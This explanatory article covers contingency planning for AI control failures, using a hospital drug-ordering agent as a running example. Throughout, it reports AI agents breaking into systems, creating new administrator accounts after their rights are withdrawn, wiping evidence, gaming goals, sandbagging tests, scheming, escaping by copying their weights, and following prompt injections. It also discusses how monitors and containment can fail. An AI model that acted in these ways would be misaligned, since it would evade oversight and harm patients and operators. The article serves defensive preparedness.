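# Contingency planning that presumes an AI control failure

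## What does it mean to plan as if control of an AI system has already been lost?

Contingency planning for an AI control failure is emergency planning for the period after the people responsible for an AI system have lost control of it. It covers who notices, who decides, how they stop the system from acting, how they restore services, and how they rehearse all of this beforehand. Most AI safety work aims instead to keep the system under control in the first place. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed adding AI to the country's existing incident-response doctrine, arguing that "prudent planning is required" in case systems fail and critical services suffer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a federal workshop on the subject, includes that passage near the beginning.

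Much of the planning concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. It uses tools and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each step.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an agent to assign beds, move appointments and reorder drugs. At seven one morning the company that operates the agent telephones. The agent no longer responds to commands, and its logins to the hospitals' systems still work. Within the hour the managers face questions like these:

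- Which accounts and passwords does the agent hold, and which other systems trust them?
- What can staff disconnect without interrupting care, and what might happen if they disconnect nothing?
- Who has the authority to order the disconnection, and can anyone reach that person?
- Which records can doctors still rely on, given that the agent could have changed drug orders, or the logs that would show the change?
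- How long can the wards admit patients and dispense drugs on paper?
- Whom do they call at the supplier, what evidence do they ask for, and what do they owe their patients?

Practitioners already ask versions of these questions. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wants organizations to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, includes the question about the supplier in a readiness check for cases where a vendor's internal test breaches a customer's systems.

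A careful study that had put the chance of this event at one in a hundred thousand per year would not help the managers answer any of these questions. However likely the event was, the agent holds the same logins and the pharmacy runs out of paper forms at the same hour.

Planners consider the likelihood of a failure earlier, when they decide how much to spend on preparation. In an invented example, paper procedures and emergency logins cost $200,000 a year and would save $50 million in a real failure, so they pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a failure is above 0.4 percent. What the procedures should contain depends instead on what the failure would look like once it had happened.

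In presumed-failure planning, planners start from the assumption that control has failed, whatever the probability, and work out what must then be ready. They can do this while thinking the failure very unlikely. Computer security specialists have planned this way for some time. "Assume breach" is one of the key principles in the US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026). It means that defenders should arrange a network as though an intruder were already inside it.

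Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand take a similar position on AI agents in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, released on May 1, 2026 (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). They conclude that until testing methods and standards mature, organizations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". They advise prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

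The six agencies' reasons concern the limits of testing. In the text that the Australian agency ASD's ACSC published, they warn that AI agents may change their behavior during an evaluation, and that an agent can satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force restarts. If tests can mislead in these ways, good test results are a weak reason to go without a contingency plan.

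Still, presuming that a system "may behave unexpectedly" falls far short of assuming that control has already been lost. Most of the guidance is preventive: giving agents narrow permissions, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and using agents only for low-risk tasks. A hospital that strictly followed the last recommendation would probably not have let an agent reorder drugs. A smaller group of measures does reflect a presumption of failure. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can roll back to one known to work, and automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves oddly. They also recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs, which would help the hospital's managers work out what they can trust.

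### Three definitions of the failure

Plans for an AI control failure differ in how they define the failure. The strictest definition comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this wording because it limits the term to catastrophes, which Gruetzemacher believes need different treatment from lesser failures.

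*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, uses "loss of control" more broadly. It applies the phrase to situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not depend on how hard it is to regain control.

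In October 2026, US agencies chose a different term, "control incident," in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote with CISA and the NSA. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' current name for advanced AI. They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

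The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in an email and the agent carries them out (a "prompt injection"), the agencies count those actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

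In the agencies' definition, "uninstructed" applies to the particular action an agent takes, rather than to its goal. Some critics doubt that the word describes much of what has happened. Fortune (2026) quotes one who objected to talk of agents "going rogue" and said that, in a case involving the AI company Anthropic, the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. The critic is partly right, because an agent that does damage is often pursuing a goal that a person gave it. But an operator who asks for a result has not asked for every means of reaching it, especially means that the operator's own rules forbid.

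The hospitals' agent shows how far the definitions diverge. Suppose a technician withdraws its administrator rights, and the agent, still trying to finish its work, uses a forgotten password to create a new administrator account. Staff notice after two hours, close the account and restore normal operations by lunch. This is a control incident under the US agencies' definition. It is not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because staff regained control within a morning. Whether it meets RAND's definition depends on what else the account could reach. Oversight failed for two hours, and the consequences were potentially catastrophic if the account could alter drug doses. Small changes to the scenario would change which definitions it meets.

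| What happens | 2026 International AI Safety Report | Somani and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password has expired and the attempt fails | Not a loss of control | Not a loss of control | Near-miss |
| The agent creates the account; staff close it within two hours | Not a loss of control | Arguable | Control incident |
| The same, but on commands that an intruder hid in an email | Not a loss of control | Arguable | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |
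| The agent copies itself to outside machines that nobody can trace | Loss of control | Loss of control | Control incident |

Whether an event meets the Safety Report's definition depends partly on the victim's preparations. After identical behavior by the agent, a hospital group with clean backups and spare logins may regain control in a morning, while one without them may have wards closed for weeks. Gruetzemacher uses this point to argue that where regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is hardening infrastructure beforehand so that the same scenario becomes merely "extremely costly". Planning for the aftermath therefore presumes a failure that people can still do something about.

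The strict definition is also hard to apply while an incident is unfolding. At seven in the morning, nobody at the hospital knows whether regaining control will take an hour or prove impossible, and managers who wait to find out will act too late. It is better to call the event that starts a plan a "control incident" and keep "loss of control" for the worst thing it can become. The agencies expect control incidents to vary in severity and want organizations to score them.

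### What has happened so far

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A sandbox is a computing environment in which a program can run without reaching anything outside it.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone's systems, by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do. Breaking out usually means getting out of a sandbox or similar enclosure. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that both had already happened, and used a running example from the spring and summer of that year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online host for AI models.

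In August 2026 Fortune reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The institute described some of the activity it found in its tests as sustained, potentially harmful and directed at real people. Because agents can wipe evidence, the hospital managers need to ask which records they can trust.

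Sourbut judges that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Full escape would ordinarily mean that a model gets its weights onto machines its developer does not control and goes on running there. An infiltrator would stay inside an organization that trusted it and work against that organization. Where the weights run matters for planning because a developer can in principle switch off an agent that has broken out but still runs on the developer's own computers, and can't do so once the weights are running elsewhere. The record so far contains control incidents, some of them serious, but no full escape. Plans for such incidents can therefore draw on experience, while plans for a strict loss of control still have to rest on argument and on analogy with other emergencies.

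### The stages of a response

Such plans are usually organized into stages taken from cybersecurity. Older NIST guidance had four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST (2025) revised that guidance to tie incident response more closely to the rest of an organization's risk management. In October 2026 the US agencies grouped their ten key practices for AI under prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Gruetzemacher adds a verification step and divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization". Together these give seven stages: prepare, detect, verify, contain, neutralize, recover and report.

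The phases of older plans carry over better than the steps within them. Saul argued in an abstract for the May 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. For the hospitals, preparation includes an inventory of the agent's logins as well as the usual backups. Detection may be the weakest phase now. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

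Verification means checking that the alarm is real. Rarity matters here because when true cases are very rare, most alarms will be false, even from a good detector. A hospital that disconnects its drug-ordering system on a false alarm needlessly harms patients. Waiting for certainty can also do harm if the agent acts faster than the people checking on it. Gruetzemacher does not cover methods of detection or verification, and holds that a response should still function when both work poorly.

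Containing an agent means stopping it from acting or spreading, which the hospitals might do by revoking its logins and cutting its network connection. The agent may still exist, perhaps with a second account that nobody has found. Neutralizing it means removing or disabling it so that staff can safely reconnect. Gruetzemacher distinguishes the two because lifting containment too early restores the conditions that made it necessary, and a system that works against its operators could leave dormant copies to activate when containment is lifted. Recovery means restoring services, data and human control, which for the hospitals includes checking every drug order the agent touched.

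Reporting comes last in the list, but some of it has to happen in the first hour. The hospitals learned of the failure only because the operator telephoned. The practices published by NIST and its partner agencies include coordination with affected parties, but they are written mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and "may also apply" to those who deploy them. They give less help to a hospital that only has such an agent in its systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST has acknowledged part of the gap. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

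## Where else do institutions plan on the presumption of failure?

Much of the early work on AI emergencies borrows openly from older fields. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning because experts in those fields prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know. The paper requires its scenarios to be plausible but doesn't try to estimate how likely they are. Nuclear power planners have worked this way for longer, and they published their reasons for how much they prepared.

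### Nuclear power: presuming a release

Nuclear engineers protect a plant in layers, so that each can catch what gets past the one before it. They call this defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
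| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers allowed for | Built-in safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents beyond the design | Extra equipment, accident management by staff |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Emergency response outside the plant |

At level 5, the planner assumes that a large amount of radioactive material has escaped and plans how to measure people's exposure, shelter or move them, and control what they eat and drink. The advisory group expected the first four levels to work, but still thought it "inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans". Operators and authorities must draw up and test these plans before a reactor starts, and rehearse them periodically afterwards.

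The group also said that engineers may not use accident management at level 4 to excuse a design flaw, and that operators may not run a plant with one layer missing just because the others remain.

Planners who presume a release must still decide which release to plan for. In 1976 an association of state radiation officials asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to name the most severe accident that local agencies should prepare for. A task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent two years on the question and declined to name one. Its report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1978), explained that accidents differ too much in their consequences for any single accident sequence to be the basis for planning. The options ranged from no planning at all, because a serious release was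 unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible.

The task force considered setting a probability below which nobody would need to plan. It rejected this partly because planners for other hazards did not work that way. Society tolerated much more likely disasters of similar size without any specific plan, and people expected plans for reactors because of how they perceived radiation. The task force called planning "a matter of prudence rather than necessity". A cost-benefit test failed because, until an accident happened, nobody could put a convincing dollar value on the harm a plan would avert.

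Instead the task force looked at the consequences of a whole range of accidents and asked what local officials would need to know in any of them. They needed to know how far away to prepare, how much time they would have, and which radioactive materials to measure. It recommended two emergency planning zones:

- Within about 10 miles, the main danger is the passing cloud, and officials prepare to shelter or evacuate people.
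- Within about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food and water, and officials prepare measures such as moving dairy cows onto stored feed.

The 10-mile figure came from comparing calculated doses with the levels at which officials should act. Even on pessimistic assumptions about weather and leakage, doses from the worst accident that designers had allowed for would not exceed the upper action levels beyond 10 miles at any site studied. Doses from a severe core melt could exceed them much farther away, but sheltering or evacuating people within 10 miles would still prevent many early deaths and injuries. Officials would improvise any response needed beyond the zones. In the worst cases, a release might begin half an hour after the first fault, so the task force put great weight on fast notification.

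The 1978 guidance did not call for new fallout shelters, stockpiles of decontamination equipment for the public, special medical facilities or public participation in exercises. Hastie testified to the US Senate that licensing rules had previously required off-site planning only within about three miles of a plant, but the task force found that planning for newly licensed plants already reached farther. The NRC endorsed the guidance while acknowledging the burden on many local governments, and its rules still cited the document in August 2026.

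The task force used probability to check its result. Drawing on an earlier safety study, it put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with wide uncertainty, and expected American reactors to accumulate about 500 reactor-years within a few years. These figures imply about a 2.5 percent chance of a core melt somewhere in the country over that period. One happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, less than four months after the task force published. A single accident does not prove the estimate wrong, but the surrounding counties had plans only for the nearest five miles and had to draft plans for 10 and then 20 miles while the accident was still going on.

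Three Mile Island also changed the procedures operators used inside the plant. Traditional procedures began from a particular event, such as a broken pipe, so an operator had to identify the accident before choosing a response. At Three Mile Island the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers then developed symptom-based procedures, which operators can follow in response to a temperature or pressure reading before anyone knows its cause. By 1996 the IAEA group saw growing support for these procedures and recommended combining them with the event-based ones.

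The five levels faced a harder test at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. Defence in depth depends on the levels being independent, but several of them needed electricity from equipment that a single tsunami could flood. The IAEA group had warned in 1996 that a flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

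The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* treats the Fukushima accident as raising questions about how effective defence in depth is. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, concluded that the accident confirmed the concept's merits. They work for EDF, the French utility, which has an interest in defending its reactors. But the two positions are compatible, because Fukushima had the right layers and their designers had overestimated how separate they were.

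In March 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. Operators must first cope with installed equipment, then use portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to supply this last stage. The 1996 group had already suggested that staff in such an emergency could improvise by cooling a reactor with any source of fresh water. The order went further by requiring plants to own the pumps, protect them from the disaster that would make them necessary, and train people to connect them. Planners assume the power is lost, so they don't need to predict which storm or flood will cause the loss.

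### Consequence management: when the cause is unknown

The US government once divided its response to terrorism between the people who stop an attack and the people who deal with its effects. President Clinton's directive PDD-39, *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (June 1995), made the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for ensuring that federal and state plans could cope with terrorism against large populations. FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997) defined the two jobs. The FBI led crisis management, which meant anticipating, preventing or resolving an attack. Consequence management meant protecting public health, restoring essential government services and providing relief. The states had primary authority for it, and FEMA led the federal help.

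Consequence managers assume that an attack has succeeded or soon will. In the *United States Government Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), six departments and agencies assumed that an attack could come at any hour with little or no warning, cause mass casualties and overwhelm state and local governments. Preparations therefore had to include joint command posts, tested state plans and a rule for handing over the lead. During a threat, FEMA staff would work in the FBI's operations center to advise on decisions likely to affect the public and to take over smoothly if prevention failed. FEMA could also move supplies before an attack if the president directed it to. If an attack came without warning, both agencies would start work at once.

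The planners paid particular attention to attacks that nobody recognizes as attacks. The only sign of a biological agent might be a growing number of patients, with no identifiable site or obvious culprit. Responders would have to treat the sick and limit contamination while others looked for the source. The agencies therefore ranked preserving life first and restoring essential services sixth, just ahead of catching the perpetrators. They also foresaw a conflict at the scene between police, who would want to preserve evidence, and rescuers, who would want to clear the site. The hospitals with the failed AI agent would have the same conflict between engineers who want to keep the corrupted drug records for investigation and pharmacists who need a clean system by evening.

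The formal division lasted less than eight years. After the attacks of September 2001, *The National Strategy for Homeland Security* (2002) counted at least five separate federal response plans and found "too many seams" between them. It partly blamed the distinction between crisis and consequence management, and argued that responses to all major incidents share the same basic elements. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) merged the two into "a single, integrated function". It also ordered a national incident management system for use "regardless of cause, size, or complexity". The merger did not settle who should lead. The trade publication Domestic Preparedness later argued that putting the homeland security secretary in charge by default had not worked, and that the agency with the most legal authority over the type of incident should lead instead.

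An exercise in Denver in May 2000 had already shown why the two jobs are hard to separate. *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes it from the Colorado health department's side. In the scenario, participants learned that someone had secretly released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts center three days earlier. There were 783 simulated cases and 123 deaths by the end of the first day, and 3,700 cases and 950 deaths by the end of the third. At least 780 of those infected had caught the disease from someone else.

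The department had little difficulty detecting the outbreak, but it struggled to keep count of cases at 22 hospitals because the staff who normally reported them had many other duties. Lines of authority were clear, but decisions were slow because so many people joined the conference calls and each agency preferred to stay in its own command center. The state ordered two million people to stay at home and then realized that they would run out of food within days. The department's main lesson was that treating patients would never reduce the load on the hospitals unless equal effort went into controlling the spread. Although this rehearsal was easier than a real attack, since the department knew the probable weekend and the possible germs about eight weeks ahead, it exposed a weakness in any plan that leaves stopping the cause to somebody else.

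### Assume breach: presuming an intruder

Organizations long defended their computer networks mainly at the boundary. A firewall kept strangers out, but users and machines inside it could reach a great deal, so an attacker who got in with one stolen password could move from system to system. Under the "assume breach" principle, which the NSA recommends, defenders presume an intruder has already got in and focus on what that intruder could reach.

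*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which NIST issued as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard description of a network built on this principle. The designer assumes that the organization's own network deserves no more trust than any other, so users get no extra trust for being inside the building or on the office network.

Every request for a file or service goes to a checkpoint. Behind it, a program called a policy engine checks who or what is asking, the condition of the device, and the rules for that resource. If it approves the request, it opens access to that resource alone, for that session, with the fewest permissions the task needs. It can withdraw access later if the behavior looks wrong. In the hospitals' case, the bed-assignment agent could see which beds were free but not open the pharmacy's records, and a request for drug orders at three in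 the morning would fail even with a valid password.

Much of this has to exist before the intrusion. The organization needs a list of its devices, accounts and data, strong identity checks, rules for who can access what, and logs of what everyone does. Responders also need these in the first hour of an emergency, when they have to find and close an intruder's accounts.

The internet company Cloudflare had such a network when an intruder entered it in November 2023, according to the account it published the following February. The intruder used credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, Cloudflare's identity supplier. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after that theft but missed four, which it wrongly believed were unused. The intruder read pages of the internal wiki, reached some source code, and tried and failed to enter a data center in São Paulo that was not yet in service.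 Staff noticed the intruder on November 23, nine days after the break-in, and ended the access the next day. They then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined nearly 4,900 systems in case the intruder had left something behind.

Cloudflare credited its zero trust controls with limiting the damage, but it also sells zero trust products, so its judgment deserves some caution. The sequence of events supports the narrower conclusion that internal barriers held after the outer one failed but did little to reveal the intruder sooner, and that one incomplete list of credentials was enough to let the intruder in.

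### What carries over to AI

Nuclear planners can draw a planning zone as a circle on a map because radiation weakens with distance. The NRC and EPA task force approximated the dose as proportional to distance from the reactor to the power of −1.5, so the dose ten times farther away is about 3 percent as large. But a copy of an AI system in another country is as capable as the original, and it can get there as fast as the files can be transferred. A planning zone for AI would have to follow logins, network connections and shared suppliers, and it could change whenever someone installed new software.

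Radiation also behaves the same way whatever the authorities do, so planners can publish an evacuation route without affecting where a cloud of radioactive iodine goes. Plague is a little closer to the AI case because it spreads by copying itself, but the bacteria in the Denver scenario could not respond to the quarantine order. Human terrorists can respond to what the authorities do, and U.S. government planners warned in 2001 that attackers might stage one event to influence the outcome of another, or aim a second explosion at the rescuers.

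An intruder in a computer network is the best match for an AI agent that is no longer under control. Intruders create new accounts, read whatever they find, and change their methods when defenders block them. At Cloudflare, the intruder went through the internal wiki, and many organizations keep their incident plans in a wiki like that. An AI agent with access to an organization's documents could do the same, so parts of the plan, such as the spare logins and the phone numbers for confirming an order, should be kept where the agent can't reach them.

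Even this analogy is imperfect, because defenders who assume a breach still trust their own tools, such as the policy engine, the monitoring software, and the scripts that shut down accounts. That trust is usually justified, but in December 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that organizations used to monitor their networks. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions, which meant giving up a monitoring tool during an intrusion.

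With AI agents this exception could become common, because organizations increasingly use them to sort alerts, write fixes and manage access. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick an automated security agent into doing what the attacker could not do directly. Wasil and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI system proposes improvements to its own enclosure and the scientists who adopt them do not always understand why they work. Responders then could not safely ask the system, or perhaps other copies of the same model, whether containment had succeeded.

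An AI control failure is in some ways easier to contain and repair than a nuclear accident. A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, which is why Fukushima's cores melted hours and days after the reactors had stopped. An AI model still confined to its developer's computers stops running when the power is cut. Engineers can also restore software from a clean copy, while a contaminated town may stay empty for years.

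The reasoning behind the portable pumps transfers best. The hospitals' managers can presume that the agent and the login system are both unusable, without predicting whether a runaway agent, a criminal or a bad update will be the cause. They can stock paper drug charts, set up emergency logins on a separate system, and have the wards practise with both. Fukushima also gives them a reason to check what their safeguards have in common. If the program that monitors the agent runs on the same model, or depends on the same login system, a single failure can disable both, and an agent, unlike the tsunami, might look for that shared weakness.

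## How does this planning differ from arguing that a system is safe?

Before the hospitals let an agent reorder drugs, somebody should have argued that this was safe. In many dangerous industries, engineers make that argument in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted them.

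A safety case is an argument that a system will stay within safe limits, whereas a presumed-failure plan starts from the assumption that it hasn't.

### How a safety case works

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, list three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument also rests on assumptions, which a careful author states. An invented safety case for the hospitals' agent might look like this:

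- **Claim:** Over the next year, while it assigns beds, moves appointments and reorders drugs, the agent will not seriously harm a patient.
- **Argument:** To do serious harm, the agent would have to get a dangerous drug order onto a ward. The pharmacy software rejects orders outside set limits. If one gets through, a monitor alerts staff, who can stop the agent within ten minutes.
- **Evidence:** Testers submitted 5,000 dangerous orders and the software rejected all but three. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, made 200 attempts and the monitor caught 198.
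- **Assumptions:** The agent holds only the four accounts on the hospitals' list. It behaves on the wards as it did in the tests. Someone trained is always on duty to receive the alerts.

Laying the case out like this makes its flaws easier to find. A reviewer might notice that the agent could also harm a patient by moving them from intensive care to an ordinary bed, with no drug order involved. The claim would then not follow from the test results, even if they were all correct.

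Even a repaired safety case leaves some risk, and someone, known in safety engineering as the "risk owner", has to accept it. Under the British standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A contingency plan starts with the risk that the owner accepted.

### Safety cases for AI in 2025 and 2026

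In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* set out a research program to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed then, focusing on loss of control. The institute reasoned that existing models were too weak to cause an irreversible loss of control, so testing their abilities was enough to show that they were safe in that respect. Stronger models would need other arguments, which nobody yet knew how to complete. Buhl and colleagues later wrote that full and correct safety cases were still not possible, partly because future models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

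Developers have adopted safety cases to different degrees. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews that September from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. A lower threshold covers models stealthy and aware enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google periodically assesses risk at that threshold, but the framework doesn't require a safety case.

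Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, though Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It does promise a risk report every three to six months, which its chief executive and another senior officer must approve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

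Google DeepMind, for example, has published a detailed argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argues that a schemer would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacks at least one of them. The evidence is mostly the model's results on test tasks.

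Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had not defined "severe harm", and that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model would lack the abilities needed for scheming in real use. The reviewers also found counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the faulty software had privileged access and ordinary checks failed, without anyone hiding anything.

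The reviewers praised Google for publishing the case at all, but could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on release or only as research. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers tend to call a model safe because tests before release found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving what has already been decided. Both criticisms are reasons to improve safety cases and, until they improve, to plan for the possibility that one is wrong.

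### Supposing that the claim is false

The hospitals' planners can build much of their plan by taking each line of the safety case and supposing the opposite.

| Line in the safety case | What the planners suppose | What they must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy software rejects dangerous orders | Dangerous doses are already on the wards | A way to trace and recall them, and a pharmacist with authority to halt dispensing |
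| The monitor alerts staff | The agent has acted for six hours without an alert | A route by which a nurse's suspicion reaches someone who can stop the agent |
| The agent holds four accounts | It holds others that nobody has listed | A way to shut out every automated account at once, and a list of the services that would also stop |
| Someone trained is on duty | That person is asleep or unreachable | A named deputy who may act without asking |

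Other parts of the plan have no counterpart in the safety case. An author who is sure the agent will never harm anyone has no reason to work out which neighboring hospital will take emergency patients, who will tell families that a dose was wrong, or who will decide that it is safe to switch the system back on.

Planners who presume that a safety claim is false do not know which safeguard or assumption failed. If an agent has seriously harmed a patient, the cause could be a broken monitor, a hidden account or a bed assignment that nobody thought dangerous. Responders therefore need some measures that work in all of these cases, like the symptom-based procedures that nuclear operators adopted after Three Mile Island.

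| | Safety case | Presumed-failure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system safe enough for this use? | What do we do now that control has failed? |
| Evidence | Model tests, red-team results, design records | Timed drills, restored backups, complete lists of accounts |
| Owner | The developer or operator who accepts the remaining risk | Everyone who must act, including hospitals, utilities and governments |
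| Audience | Those who approve or refuse the system, and their reviewers | Those on duty when it fails |
| Success | The system is used only where the claim is true | People suffer less harm than they would have without the plan |

The difference in ownership matters most for people outside the AI industry. At Google and Anthropic, company officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital has no part in that decision and usually cannot check the evidence, but it can still check its supply of paper drug charts. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safety evidence before release, incident reporting and a power to stop a system as separate gaps in the country's rules. Somani and colleagues recommend both safety cases and emergency measures, and warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant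 control over resources before anyone detects it.

### What preparation is worth

Planners still have to justify preparing for something they may think very unlikely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue from recent history that national leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 11 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly did not plan for the most difficult forms they might take, so they had to improvise.

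Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and think nobody can know exactly what path it will take. They conclude that leaders should debate AI strategy with humility but prepare for crises now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. They add that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

Their subject is geopolitical upheaval in general, which would include a control failure. The argument gives good grounds for preparing without a forecast, but not for deciding how much to prepare. All three examples are trends that ended in a crisis, and a government that had prepared for every worrying trend would also have spent money on many that didn't.

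The break-even sum for paper procedures and emergency logins has a general form. Let *p* be the chance of a control failure in a given year, *L*₀ the loss if nobody has prepared, *L*₁ the loss if they have, and *C* the yearly cost of the plan. On average the plan pays for itself if

*p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *C*.

Suppose that a severe failure would cost a country $100 billion without a contingency plan and $60 billion with one, and that the plan costs $50 million a year. The plan saves $40 billion when it is needed, so it breaks even if the yearly probability of failure is 0.125 percent ($50 million divided by $40 billion), or one in 800. Someone who puts that probability at 1 percent should expect the plan to save $400 million a year, compared with its yearly cost of $50 million.

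These figures are invented, and only the form of the calculation applies to real decisions. The plan's value depends on the difference between the two losses, not on the size of the disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make decision-makers treat loss of control as a security priority. That is 40 times the break-even point in the example, and at 5 percent the plan would be worth its cost even if it reduced the loss by only a little over $1 billion. But where no response would help, *L*₀ and *L*₁ are equal, and even a high chance of disaster is a reason to spend on prevention rather than on a plan.

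### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The $60 billion figure is based on the plan working when people need it, which depends partly on what the plan has in common with the safeguards that have just failed.

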